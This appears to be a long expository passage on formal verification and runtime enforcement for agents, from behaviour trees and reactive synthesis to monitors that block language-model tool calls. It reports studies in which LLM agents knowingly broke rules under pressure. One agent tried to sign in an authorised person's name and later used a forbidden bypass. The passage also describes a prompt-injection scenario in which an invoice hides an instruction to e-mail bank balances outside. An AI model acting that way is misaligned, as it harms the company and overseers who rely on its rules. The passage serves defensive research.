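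### Keeping a robot's battery charged

Behaviour trees also let a designer separate a safety requirement from the rest of the task. In a sequence, the left-hand child gets the first tick, so it can keep control until the system is safe. Colledanchise and Ögren prove that the whole sequence is then safe, almost regardless of what the right-hand child does.

In one example, the left-hand child guarantees the power supply and the right-hand child does "other tasks". The power-supply child takes control when the battery falls to 20 per cent, drives the robot to the charger and keeps it there until the battery is full. The robot is never more than 100 units from the charger, and driving one unit uses 0.1 per cent of the battery. Because the other tasks use less than 5 per cent in any one time step, the battery is still above 15 per cent when the power-supply child takes over. The journey back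 uses at most 10 per cent, so the robot arrives with more than 5 per cent left.

The proof still holds if a developer replaces the other tasks with any that stay within the limits on distance and power use. The repaired two-layer robot, whose stop behaviour suppresses everything else, has the same advantage.

Colledanchise and Ögren show that a subsumption design can be rewritten as a fallback. The designer puts the behaviours in order from highest to lowest priority. Each behaviour returns Running if it needs to act and Failure if it does not. For a robot with three behaviours, the tree is

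> Fallback(stop if overheated, recharge if needed, do other tasks)

The fallback node gives control to the highest-priority behaviour that needs to act. The lemma treats subsumption as a choice by priority and leaves out the timers and partial overrides of Brooks's 1986 robot. It also does not show that the robot reaches a goal. The behaviours never return Success, so the behaviour tree never does either, and the theorems about finite-time success do not apply.

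Software can check larger trees. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, automatically translates trees into a formal language that a model checker can analyse. The robot can then run the translated version instead of the original, which removes the risk that the verified tree differs from the one in use. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present a tool that checks temporal-logic properties of a tree and can also generate a Python or Haskell program from it. They have used it on several autonomous robots, in some cases to verify monitors. With such tools, a programmer need not find a measure of progress by hand but must describe the robot's surroundings in a form the checker can handle.

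### Synthesis as a game

The designer of a teleo-reactive sequence or a behaviour tree usually writes the program first and then proves something about it. Reactive synthesis, like RULER and GAPPS, uses software to write the program. It computes a program that satisfies a given specification, if one exists. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem more than half a century ago. Walukiewicz's *Synthesis with finite automata* describes it as a game in which the environment chooses an input and the device chooses an output, taking turns forever. The device wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. A correct program is a strategy that wins whatever the environment does.

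The device has to choose each output without knowing future inputs, so some reasonable-looking specifications are impossible to meet. Walukiewicz considers a device that reads and writes 0s and 1s. It must write finitely many 1s if it reads infinitely many 1s, and infinitely many if it reads finitely many. No device can do this as the input arrives, although a suitable output is easy to find for any input known in advance. The environment sends 0s until the device writes a 1, which it must eventually do in case no more 1s arrive. The environment then sends a single 1, followed by 0s again. By repeating this, it makes the device write infinitely many 1s in response to infinitely many 1s, which violates the specification.

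A specification is unrealisable if no program can satisfy it. This finding is much more informative than a failed test, because it means that some behaviour of the environment, allowed by the stated assumptions, makes every possible program fail. Suppose a designer wants an invoice agent that gets every approved invoice paid within 30 days, and assumes only that the bank carries out a repeated order eventually. The specification is unrealisable because the bank may take 31 days. Better code can't fix this, so the designer has to relax the deadline or find a bank that guarantees one.

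For specifications in full linear temporal logic, the logic of □, ◇ and U, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If it took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for a formula of length n, it would take 65,536 steps for n = 4 and over four billion for n = 5. Practical tools therefore often use a restricted form called Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes the standard GR(1) specification as an implication with the environment's obligations on the left and the agent's on the right. Each side consists of initial conditions, conditions that always hold (□), and conditions that hold infinitely often (□◇).

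For the invoice agent, suppose that approvals and payments are permanent and that the bank pays only on an order from the agent. The rest of the specification can be

> assume: □◇(¬pay(x) ∨ paid(x))
>
> guarantee: □(pay(x) → approved(x)) and □◇(¬approved(x) ∨ paid(x))

The assumption means that the bank eventually carries out the payment if the agent keeps sending it at every step. The guarantees are precedence and response, rewritten in the permitted form. A winning strategy is to do nothing until the manager approves the invoice, then send the payment at every step until the bank has paid.

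A synthesis program finds such strategies by working backwards, much as Nilsson's programmer does by hand. It starts with the goal states and adds every state from which the agent can force a move into the set in one step, whatever the environment does. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. From a state added in round n, the agent can reach the goal in at most n steps, so the program produces a measure of progress along with the strategy. GR(1) needs three nested loops of this kind, because the agent must meet its goals again and again and may have to wait while the environment fails to do what is assumed of it. According to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), the number of backward steps is only quadratic.

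*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) gives the overall complexity as polynomial in the number of states. GR(1) therefore avoids one of the two exponentials, but the number of states still doubles with each yes-or-no variable.

### Controllers that win by cheating

A synthesised controller satisfies its specification by construction, but it may do so in a way that nobody wanted. Suppose the designer of the invoice agent had written the assumption about the bank as □◇paid(x), meaning that the bank pays sooner or later. Because the bank pays only on an order, a controller that never sends one makes the assumption false and satisfies the specification vacuously, without paying anybody.

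*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) studies such problems in robot controllers. It uses an established test for faulty assumptions, which replaces the agent's goals with a single impossible goal and runs the synthesis again. If the agent can still win, it can do so only by making the environment break the assumptions made about it.

Conner and colleagues found that controllers can also fail in less obvious ways when they generated them for a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated warehouse-style robot and a small drone. They compared several ways of specifying that an action which sometimes fails should eventually succeed. One of these led to realisable specifications whose controllers could enter a cycle from which the goal was unreachable. Only one formulation produced usable controllers in all six comparisons within the time and memory allowed.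 They therefore added a program that searches each finished controller for deadlocks and such cycles, and blocks its installation if it has any. Their results suggest that designers still need to check controllers, even though synthesis was supposed to make this unnecessary, because a specification is as easy to get wrong as a program.

Deriving the specification from recorded behaviour runs into the same difficulty. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* reports that the formulas found by an existing general-purpose tool were either unrealisable or so weak that a single-state controller satisfied them.

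### How hard is it to find out whether an agent exists?

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist who works on agents, asked a more basic question. Given a description of an environment and a task, can any agent be guaranteed to succeed? He considered achievement tasks, in which the agent must bring about one of a set of goal states, and maintenance tasks, in which it must avoid a set of bad states. These correspond to simple ◇ and □ properties, respectively.

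If the number of actions is suitably bounded, deciding whether a successful agent exists is PSPACE-complete for both achievement and maintenance tasks. It is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Without a limit on the number of actions, no algorithm can decide the question for either kind of task. A search will still find a successful agent for an achievement task if there is one, but no search is guaranteed to do so for maintenance tasks.

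These results are consistent with the polynomial time bound for GR(1) synthesis. In Wooldridge's model, the environment's response may depend on the whole history so far, and the input is a compact description of how it responds. The GR(1) bound is polynomial in the size of the full set of states, which must already include whatever history matters.

Stewart (2003), in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, classified the bounded problems by the number of environment states and available actions. Depending on these numbers, the non-trivial cases range from P-complete, solvable in polynomial time, to PSPACE-complete.

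If the agent has to be reactive, its action depends only on the current state, so it is a table with one action for each state. The problem is then to decide whether some table works against every possible response of the environment. This problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is believed to be easier than PSPACE but still beyond any efficient algorithm. The restriction also rules out some solutions, because some tasks can be done only by an agent with memory.

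*Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022) considers teams of identical reflex agents that can observe their whole environment and never make an error in sensing or movement. Even under these conditions, deciding whether a given team does its task is intractable in general, and so is designing a team by choosing controllers from a library. Teleo-reactive sequences and behaviour trees avoid this difficulty only because their designers supply an order of rules or regions through which the agent can move in one direction.

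## What does a rule guarantee when it is given to the language model itself?

In a teleo-reactive program or a behaviour tree, a rule is part of the code that selects the action. A developer who builds the invoice agent around a language model can instead write the rule as a sentence, such as "never pay an invoice that the manager has not approved". She can put the sentence in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it acts, train the model to follow the sentence, or give it to a second language model that checks each tool call the first one proposes.

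### From a sentence to a tool call

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From all the tokens in its input it computes a score zᵢ for each token i that could come next, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The surrounding program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats. Once the tokens form a complete call, such as pay(17), the program runs it.

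A rule in the prompt is part of the model's input. It changes the scores, usually in the direction the developer wants, but exp(z) is greater than zero for every score z, so no wording can reduce a token's probability to zero. The probability of a whole call is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero, though it may be tiny. If nothing outside the model blocks the call, the agent pays an unapproved invoice in some possible run, and the precedence property is false. Many programs discard unlikely tokens or always take the most likely one. This excludes most calls for any given input, but proving that it always excludes unapproved payments would require examining every input.

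In training, people or another model grade the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-graded answers more likely. The agent can then run without being given the rule's text. But the algorithm measures success only on the training examples, not on other inputs. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, say that such training makes unwanted outputs much rarer but cannot guarantee their absence.

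With a judge, the program runs a call only if the second model answers "allow". A developer can prove something about this arrangement:

> □(pay(x) → allowed(x))

The result resembles the one about BDI agents that never choose an option they believe to be unsafe. It does not connect allowed(x) with approved(x), because the judge also computes its answer from scores and probabilities. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls a judge of this kind "another stochastic model call".

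### Why the earlier methods do not carry over

In the AgentSpeak version of the invoice agent, pay(X) occurs in only one plan, and anyone can read that plan's guard. A language-model agent has a list of tools but no list of the conditions under which it will use them.

Trying every input is also infeasible. The hardest satellite check involved 256 combinations of percepts at each step, but an e-mail of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Nazeri and colleagues describe the same problem for outputs, where the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

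Abstraction, which kept the satellite checks small, does not help here. A language model has no guards, so an engineer cannot tell which differences between two e-mails it ignores, or which details a check can safely leave out.

### How far proofs about neural networks reach

Researchers can prove some properties of a network directly from its weights. A typical verification tool starts with a region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. For each layer in turn, it computes a shape that encloses every value the layer could produce from those inputs. If the final shape contains no wrong answer, the network is right on every input in the region.

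The shapes used to enclose a network's possible outputs are usually larger than necessary. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron passes x on unchanged, and the next layer subtracts x from that neuron's output. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only each neuron's range gives a range of −2 to 2. When the enclosure includes a wrong answer, the tool must either split the region and try again or stop without a proof. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the verification problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Tools for large networks therefore usually leave some true properties unproved.

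An annual competition gives a fair idea of the usual scale. These are some of the networks that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list among the entries:

| Network | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's reworded versions gets the right class |
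| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets a condition over given ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The 138-million-parameter classifier was also the largest network listed a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model that companies can run themselves, has over 800 times as many parameters. The transformers in the table, which share their basic design with language models, are much smaller than the classifier. The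 competition does not cover all research, and Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, that aims at large GPT models.

Work on actual language models has so far proved modest properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Its method is meant to extend findings about attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, from one input to all inputs very close to it. In the second of the model's twelve layers, the method succeeded in 47.9 per cent of 480 cases for inputs within a distance of 0.001.

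The invoice rule is a different kind of property because it covers every e-mail without a genuine approval, and those e-mails do not form a small box around one example. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of an approval, and a completely rewritten approval can keep its meaning. The sentence classifier in the table only partly avoids this difficulty. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space, and the proof starts from that point, so it does not show that every rewording of the sentence lands inside the box.

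### What a thousand clean tests show

Testing needs no access to the weights. The earlier bound of 3/2,000 after 2,000 clean tests comes from a short calculation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

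The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For n = 1,000 the bound is 0.3 per cent. A company that handles 1,000 invoices a day could make three wrong payments a day, or about 1,100 a year, without the test result being especially surprising. Lowering the bound to one wrong payment a year would take about 1.1 million clean tests.

The true rate may be far below the bound. But if it were 1 in 10,000, about 90 per cent of tests on 1,000 invoices would show no errors, and the agent would still make a wrong payment every ten days on average.

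Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of the bound, which gives 0.37 per cent for the same test. They apply it to repeated outputs from a single prompt, so it covers only that prompt. Their main contribution is a lower bound on the probability of harm. They steer a search through the model's possible outputs towards harmful ones and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. Any harmful outputs the search missed would only raise the total. The method can therefore prove that a model sometimes produces harmful outputs, even when ordinary sampling has found none, but it cannot prove that the model never does.

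The 3/n formula multiplies the same factor n times, so it holds only if the tests are independent and come from the same source as the real invoices. A fraudster's invoices break that condition. If one wording in a billion makes the agent pay, even a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. But a fraudster who finds that wording can put it in every invoice he sends, and the violation rate for his invoices is then 100 per cent.

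Inputs can also shift without an attacker. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tests models small enough to run on a user's device. Putting earlier, correct decisions in the context of one model, Nemotron-3.5, raised its violation rate by 47.5 percentage points. An invoice agent that keeps the day's correct payments in its context might therefore be more likely to break a rule on its 500th invoice than in a test that started afresh for each invoice.

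Repeating a test on the same item also reveals less than testing different items. Without the precedents, another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, had an estimated 92 per cent chance of at least one violation over ten different restricted items, but only 33 per cent over ten requests for the same item. The failures were concentrated on particular items, so a test that reuses a few invoices can miss most of them.

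### How often current models break rules

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built *Unfinished-Bench*, a set of 97 office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. They tested 12 models with publicly available weights. In one version of each task, the user stated the rule in the request, and in another, the rule appeared only in a company document that the task pointed to. In some runs, the team also told the agent to finish the task, and software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Code checked whether the agent had broken the rule.

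| Average violation rate | Rule in the user's request | Rule in a company document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

Every task put the rule in conflict with the goal, so these rates do not describe ordinary office work. They show how much a rule's effect depends on the conditions and the model. The rate for gpt-oss-120b was 12.9 per cent in the mildest condition and 89.7 per cent in the harshest, where the rate for GLM 5.3 was 1.0 per cent.

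Agents that broke the rule had rarely overlooked it. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure, 98.3 per cent of violations came after the rule had appeared in the agent's input. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting.

One case closely resembles the invoice agent. A research grant payment needed two signatures and had one. The written procedure allowed staff to bypass the signature check only to resend a payment that the bank had returned. The agent, running on Gemma 4 12B, first tried to sign in an authorised person's name, which the payment tool rejected. It then stopped and reported that a signature was missing. After the second automatic message telling it to continue, it noted that the bypass was for returned payments and used it anyway. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the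 same model had still not made the payment after six messages.

For trained rules, the nearest evidence concerns the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. *BMMS* (2026) tests models under pressure on the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec, which are rules without exceptions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a violation rate of 41.5 per cent, and a newer OpenAI model had a rate of 31.7 per cent. Two Claude models from Anthropic, which did not write these rules, had rates of 22.0 and 23.2 per cent. Whether a company wrote a rule is evidently a poor guide to whether its models follow it.

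Reddy and colleagues studied agents that handle airline bookings under a policy in the prompt. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. An agent using gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6 per cent of its attempts, but it completed only 8 per cent of the tasks correctly on all five tries. In 78 per cent of its failures, no tool returned an error that could have warned an operator. With the newer gpt-5.2, checks outside the model flagged a call in 43 of 250 runs. That figure probably overstates the violations, because only 5 per cent of one check's alarms were correct with the older model.

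Further work could change all these figures considerably. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and gave the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims. They found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks.

### How reliable is a judge model?

Lee and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge to classify how and why violations had happened. When it labelled 21 runs a second time, its answers matched the first ones for 86 to 100 per cent of the runs, depending on the question. This measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy, since it could make the same mistake twice. Dantas and colleagues rated studies as having a high risk of bias if they relied on a judge model without independently established answers.

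Before relying on a judge, a company would need to measure two error rates by comparing the judge's decisions with human decisions on the company's own invoices. Suppose the judge allows 10 per cent of wrong payments and blocks 2 per cent of correct ones. If the agent attempts 1,000 payments a day and three are wrong, about two wrong payments a week get through, and the judge blocks about 20 correct ones every day. The estimate of two a week assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the agent's. If both models read the same forged approval, the judge may well make the same mistake as the agent, and more wrong payments will get through.

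### What these rules are good for

Many instructions have no exact formal equivalent. A manager may reply "fine by me once they've corrected the VAT", and somebody has to decide whether and when that counts as approval. An accountant would also want to query an invoice for work nobody remembers ordering, which is hard to state as a formal condition. A language model can often apply a written instruction sensibly in such cases, whereas a program that checks formal conditions needs someone to turn the manager's e-mail into approved(x) first.

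Stating a rule in the prompt can also help when the agent lacks some of the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 study of policies that depend on hidden facts, added general company rules to the prompt but withheld the details needed to apply them to particular cases. Violations still fell from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases, according to human reviewers. Lee and colleagues similarly found that agents broke a rule much less often when the user stated it in the request than when it was only in a document, and moving a rule into the request takes almost no effort.

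Rules given to the model also affect its choices before anything needs blocking. A program outside the model can refuse an unapproved payment, but the agent then has to find something better to do, such as asking the manager. An instruction to ask first makes the agent more likely to ask. It also makes the agent more likely to pay the invoices the manager has approved, which refusing payments cannot do.

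## Which rules can a program outside the language model enforce?

A program that refuses unapproved payments has to decide whether to allow each tool call before the call runs, knowing only what has happened so far. Computer scientists worked out what such a monitor can enforce long before language-model agents existed, because they wanted to run untrusted programs safely.

### A monitor that can only halt the agent

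Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that see a program's actions one at a time, just before each one runs, and can either let the action run or halt the program. Such a monitor enforces a property P if it halts every run outside P and never halts a run in P. It follows in four steps that P is a safety property:

1. Take any run σ outside P. The monitor halts it at some moment, when it has seen only a finite opening part σᵢ, including the action about to run.
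2. The monitor has no other information, so its decision depends only on σᵢ.
3. It therefore halts every run that begins with σᵢ, whatever comes afterwards.
4. Because it never halts a run in P, no continuation of σᵢ is in P.

So P is a safety property, but the response property is not. A monitor that halted the invoice agent because an approved invoice was still unpaid would also halt the run in which the agent was going to pay at the next step.

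The theorem sets an upper limit, but a monitor cannot enforce every safety property within it. "Paid within 30 days" is a safety property, but it is violated when day 31 begins, which a monitor cannot prevent. Basin et al. (2012) therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, go further and arrange all actions in a lattice, an ordering by how much control the monitor has over them. In the invoice agent, a monitor could block a payment and could block or send a reminder to the manager, but it could only observe the manager's approval and the bank's reply.

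According to Basin, Schneider's result also requires that a run's sequence of actions be enough to judge whether the run complies. Some secrecy rules do not meet this condition. For example, whether an e-mail reveals the company's bank balance depends on whether the e-mail would have been different if the balance had been different, and one cannot tell that from a single run.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

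*Edit Automata* analyses more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can halt the program, suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. These powers let them enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by an entry in the company's accounts. This rule has the same form as response, so it is not a safety property. An edit automaton can hold back the payment and everything the program does after it until the program makes the entry, then release all these actions in their original order. If the program never makes the entry, the automaton never releases the payment. In both cases, the actions that reach the outside world satisfy the rule. If a program always makes its entries, its actions are delayed but otherwise unchanged.

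This trick works only if the monitored program carries on without a reply. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which the surrounding program adds the result of each tool call to the model's input before the model chooses its next call. If the monitor holds back pay(17), the model receives no result and never makes the entry that the monitor is waiting for. The monitor could return an invented result, such as "payment accepted", but if the bank then rejected the payment, the accounts would contain a false entry and the model would continue as if the payment had been accepted.

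The monitor can therefore safely hold back a call only when it can predict the result, as it can when the call adds a line to a log. Inserting a call is easier. The monitor can let the payment run and then add the log entry itself, but it must tell the model, which might otherwise add a second entry.

### A monitor with three states

A monitor for the invoice agent can be very small. For each invoice x, it keeps one of three states, starting with "unapproved":

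| State for x | Manager approves x | Model proposes pay(x) | Bank reports a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | move to Approved | block | no change |
| Approved | no change | allow, move to Sent | no change |
| Sent | no change | block | move to Approved |

All other calls pass unchanged. The approval reaches the monitor from the company's approval system and not from the model.

Two states would be enough to enforce precedence. The third stops plan D of the AgentSpeak program from paying twice after a lost confirmation, because the monitor stays in Sent and blocks the second payment.

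A proof by induction shows that every permitted trace satisfies precedence. The claim is that two things are true after any number of events:

> (a) every pay(x) that has run came after the manager approved x;
>
> (b) if the state is Approved or Sent, the manager has approved x.

At the start, no payment has run and the state is Unapproved, so both are true. Suppose both are true after n events, and consider the next event.

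- If the manager approves x, no payment runs, and (b) is true because the approval has now happened.
- If the model proposes pay(x), the monitor allows it only in the state Approved. By (b), the manager has already approved x, so (a) remains true. The new state is Sent, and (b) remains true as well.
- If the bank reports a rejection, no payment runs. The state can change only from Sent to Approved, and (b) was already true in Sent.
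- Any other event leaves the state and the list of payments as they were.

Both statements are therefore true after every finite number of events. Any violation of precedence would occur after finitely many events, so no run violates it.

The model appears in the proof only as a source of proposals, so the result holds for any weights, any prompt and any text that a fraudster hides in an invoice. The proof assumes that every payment passes through the monitor. In the graph for a single invoice, the monitor removes the arrow from s0 to s4.

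Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on language-model agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. This limit matters little for a rule like precedence, because checking each step guarantees, by induction, that the whole run follows the rule. But the limit is serious if "safe" means that the agent completes its task without doing harm on the way, because no check on a single step can establish that.

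### Why the monitor cannot make the agent pay

Suppose the manager approves invoice 17 and the model then does nothing except look up exchange rates. The monitor correctly allows each lookup. Invoice 17 is never paid, and the monitor has no payment call to act on.

A monitor that can insert actions could send the payment itself as soon as it enters the state Approved. Under the earlier assumption about the bank, every approved invoice would then be paid. But an ordinary program would be making the payments, and the company would hardly need a language model for that. This works here because an approved invoice already fixes the amount and the payee. If the task were to settle a dispute with a supplier, nobody could specify in advance which message the monitor should insert.

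If the duty to pay has a deadline, the monitor has to act early. Suppose a transfer takes exactly three days. If the agent has sent nothing by the end of day 27 after an approval, the trace has not yet violated the 30-day rule, but every continuation will. The monitor needs lookahead, a search through the possible continuations, to identify day 27 as the last day it can send the payment or alert somebody.

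Dead ends can also arise without a clock. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every batch of payments it opens, and another forbids any call after it logs out. Logging out while a batch is open breaks neither rule at that moment, but the agent can then no longer close the batch without breaking the second rule. A monitor with lookahead blocks the logout when the model proposes it.

One good continuation is enough if the agent controls every step in it. If some steps also depend on the bank, the monitor has to check whether the agent can succeed whatever the bank does, as in a synthesis game.

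### Rules about the pending call

The simplest rules refer only to the call that the model is proposing. In AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, a rule consists of a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. An AgentSpec-style rule for the invoice agent, written out in words, might be

```
trigger:      the agent is about to call pay(x, amount, account)
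predicate:    account is not in the supplier register
enforcement:  reject the call
```

Progent, another system from 2025, controls which tools an agent may call and which arguments it may use. A company could use it to permit payments of up to £5,000 to registered accounts and refuse all other payments.

If ordinary code evaluates the condition, every matching call gets the same treatment, however the model arrived at it. The guarantee is an invariant such as

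> □(pay(x, amount, account) → registered(account))

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) classify both AgentSpec and Progent as deterministic. They add that neither can track how data influenced a call or follow that influence from one agent to another.

Precedence involves more than one call, but a rule of this type can still enforce it if the company's database records approvals and the rule can look them up. The history is then part of the stored state, as in the earlier graph. A rule such as "log in before reading an order" is harder to enforce if no tool records the login.

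The guarantee also depends on who writes the rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Progent as using a language model to rewrite its specification dynamically. A monitor can enforce a rewritten rule as strictly as the original, but nothing proves that the new rule is what the company wanted. Palumbo and colleagues raise the same objection to Conseca, which uses a language model to write a new policy for each task.

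### Rules about earlier calls

Agent-C keeps a record of all tool calls and their results, so its rules can refer to order. In its rule language, the precedence rule for invoices would look roughly like this:

```
before( pay(invoice=x), True,
        f:get_approval(invoice=y), x == y && output(f) == "approved" )
```

Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists":

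Whenever the agent calls pay(x), it has already called get_approval(x) and received the result "approved".

Other rule forms require a later call (`after`), require two calls in sequence, or restrict every call to a given tool. Rules can also check the current state of a tool, for example whether a refund is going to the card that paid for the order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and passes the extended record to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 looks ahead for a continuation under which the whole trace satisfies the rules. If Z3 finds none, or does not answer in time, Agent-C discards the call. A slow check can therefore prevent the agent from completing a task, but it cannot let a violation through.

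With an open-weight model, Agent-C can back up to the start of the call and generate a different one. Commercial providers do not reveal all the token probabilities that this requires, so Agent-C prompts their models again instead. If the model has not produced an acceptable call after a fixed number of attempts, the system records an error message, which the model receives at its next turn.

Agent-C's developers prove two theorems. First, if the trace so far can still be completed without breaking the rules, that remains true after any call the system returns. Second, every run that finishes with the marker for a safe ending satisfies all the rules. The second theorem doesn't cover runs that finish with an error. For example, if a rule requires a payment after each approval and the model stops without paying, Agent-C detects the missing payment but doesn't make it, and the run finishes with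 an error.

The lookahead is also optimistic, because it accepts a call if some possible results of later calls would let the agent finish safely. Suppose the agent must record every payment, and may record it only after a successful request for a receipt. Z3 will accept the payment because the request could succeed. If the bank's receipt service stays down, the agent can never finish safely.

### Agent-C's measured results

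The developers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a written policy. Their comparisons included AgentSpec, for which they encoded the same policies, and DynaGuard, a judge model that reads the policy in English. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model:

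| | Retail: obeyed the policy | Retail: task done within it | Airline: obeyed the policy | Airline: task done within it | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |

Agent-C took 44 per cent longer than the unguarded agent. AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks, though it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. A rival team wrote the AgentSpec rules, so the table is weak evidence of how AgentSpec would perform with rules written by its own developers.

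Without a guard, stronger models obeyed more often but still broke the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93.0 per cent of ordinary tasks and the airline policy in 70.0 per cent. The developers also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which the customer pushes for something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. On the retail ones, Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the policy in 23.5 per cent of tasks and carried out the harmful request in 29.4 per cent (5 of 17). With Agent-C, it obeyed the policy in all of them and carried out none of the harmful requests. It also completed more of the ordinary retail tasks, 80.5 per cent compared with 76.5 per cent without Agent-C.

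Compared with prompting again, backing up within a call raised task completion from 36.5 to 42.1 per cent on retail tasks with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and cut output tokens by up to 54 per cent across the two settings.

### What does 100 per cent conformance mean?

The developers translated the benchmark's written policies into Agent-C rules, ran the agent under those rules, then scored conformance by checking the finished traces against the same rules. A system that discards every call that breaks a rule should score 100 per cent on that rule. The figure confirms that the software works as the theorems predict, but it is very little evidence that the rules capture the written policy.

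The consent rule requires the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing an order. The developers added a tool called action_confirmed, which records the customer's approval, and wrote rules that require a call to it before any change. But the language model makes that call. If it records consent that the customer never gave, the trace still conforms to the rules. A monitor for the invoice agent would have the same weakness if the model could report the manager's approval.

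Other parts of the policy restrict what the agent says. The retail policy forbids the agent from making up information or giving subjective recommendations, and a check on tool calls cannot detect either.

The zero for harm is more informative, because the developers scored it against separate, hand-written lists of malicious actions. None of the 34 attacks got past the encoded rules. The same team wrote the attacks and the rules, so the attacks were not a random sample. If they had been, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of attacks that the rules miss would be about 8 per cent. The theorem makes it unnecessary to test whether the encoded rules can be violated, but the rules themselves still need testing.

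Writing rules takes expertise, so the developers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into rules. Qwen3-8B scored the same with these rules as with the hand-written ones. The translation prompt included a worked example and a list of the available checks on tool state, which must have helped. Dantas and colleagues cite another benchmark, on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

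### Rules about where data came from

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to e-mail the company's bank balances to an outside address. The agent reads the invoice, looks up the balances and prepares the e-mail. Each call is harmless by itself, and so is their order, since the agent may have good reasons to read an invoice, check the balances and then write to a supplier. The e-mail is dangerous because both an outsider's text and confidential data have influenced it.

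Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE to enforce rules of this kind. It records every message, tool call and result as a node in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then statements that can refer to themselves. A rule for the invoice agent could be

```
Outside(e) :- FromSupplier(e).
Outside(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Outside(d).
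Secret(e)  :- BankData(e).
Secret(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)    :- EmailToOutsider(a), Outside(a), Secret(a).
```

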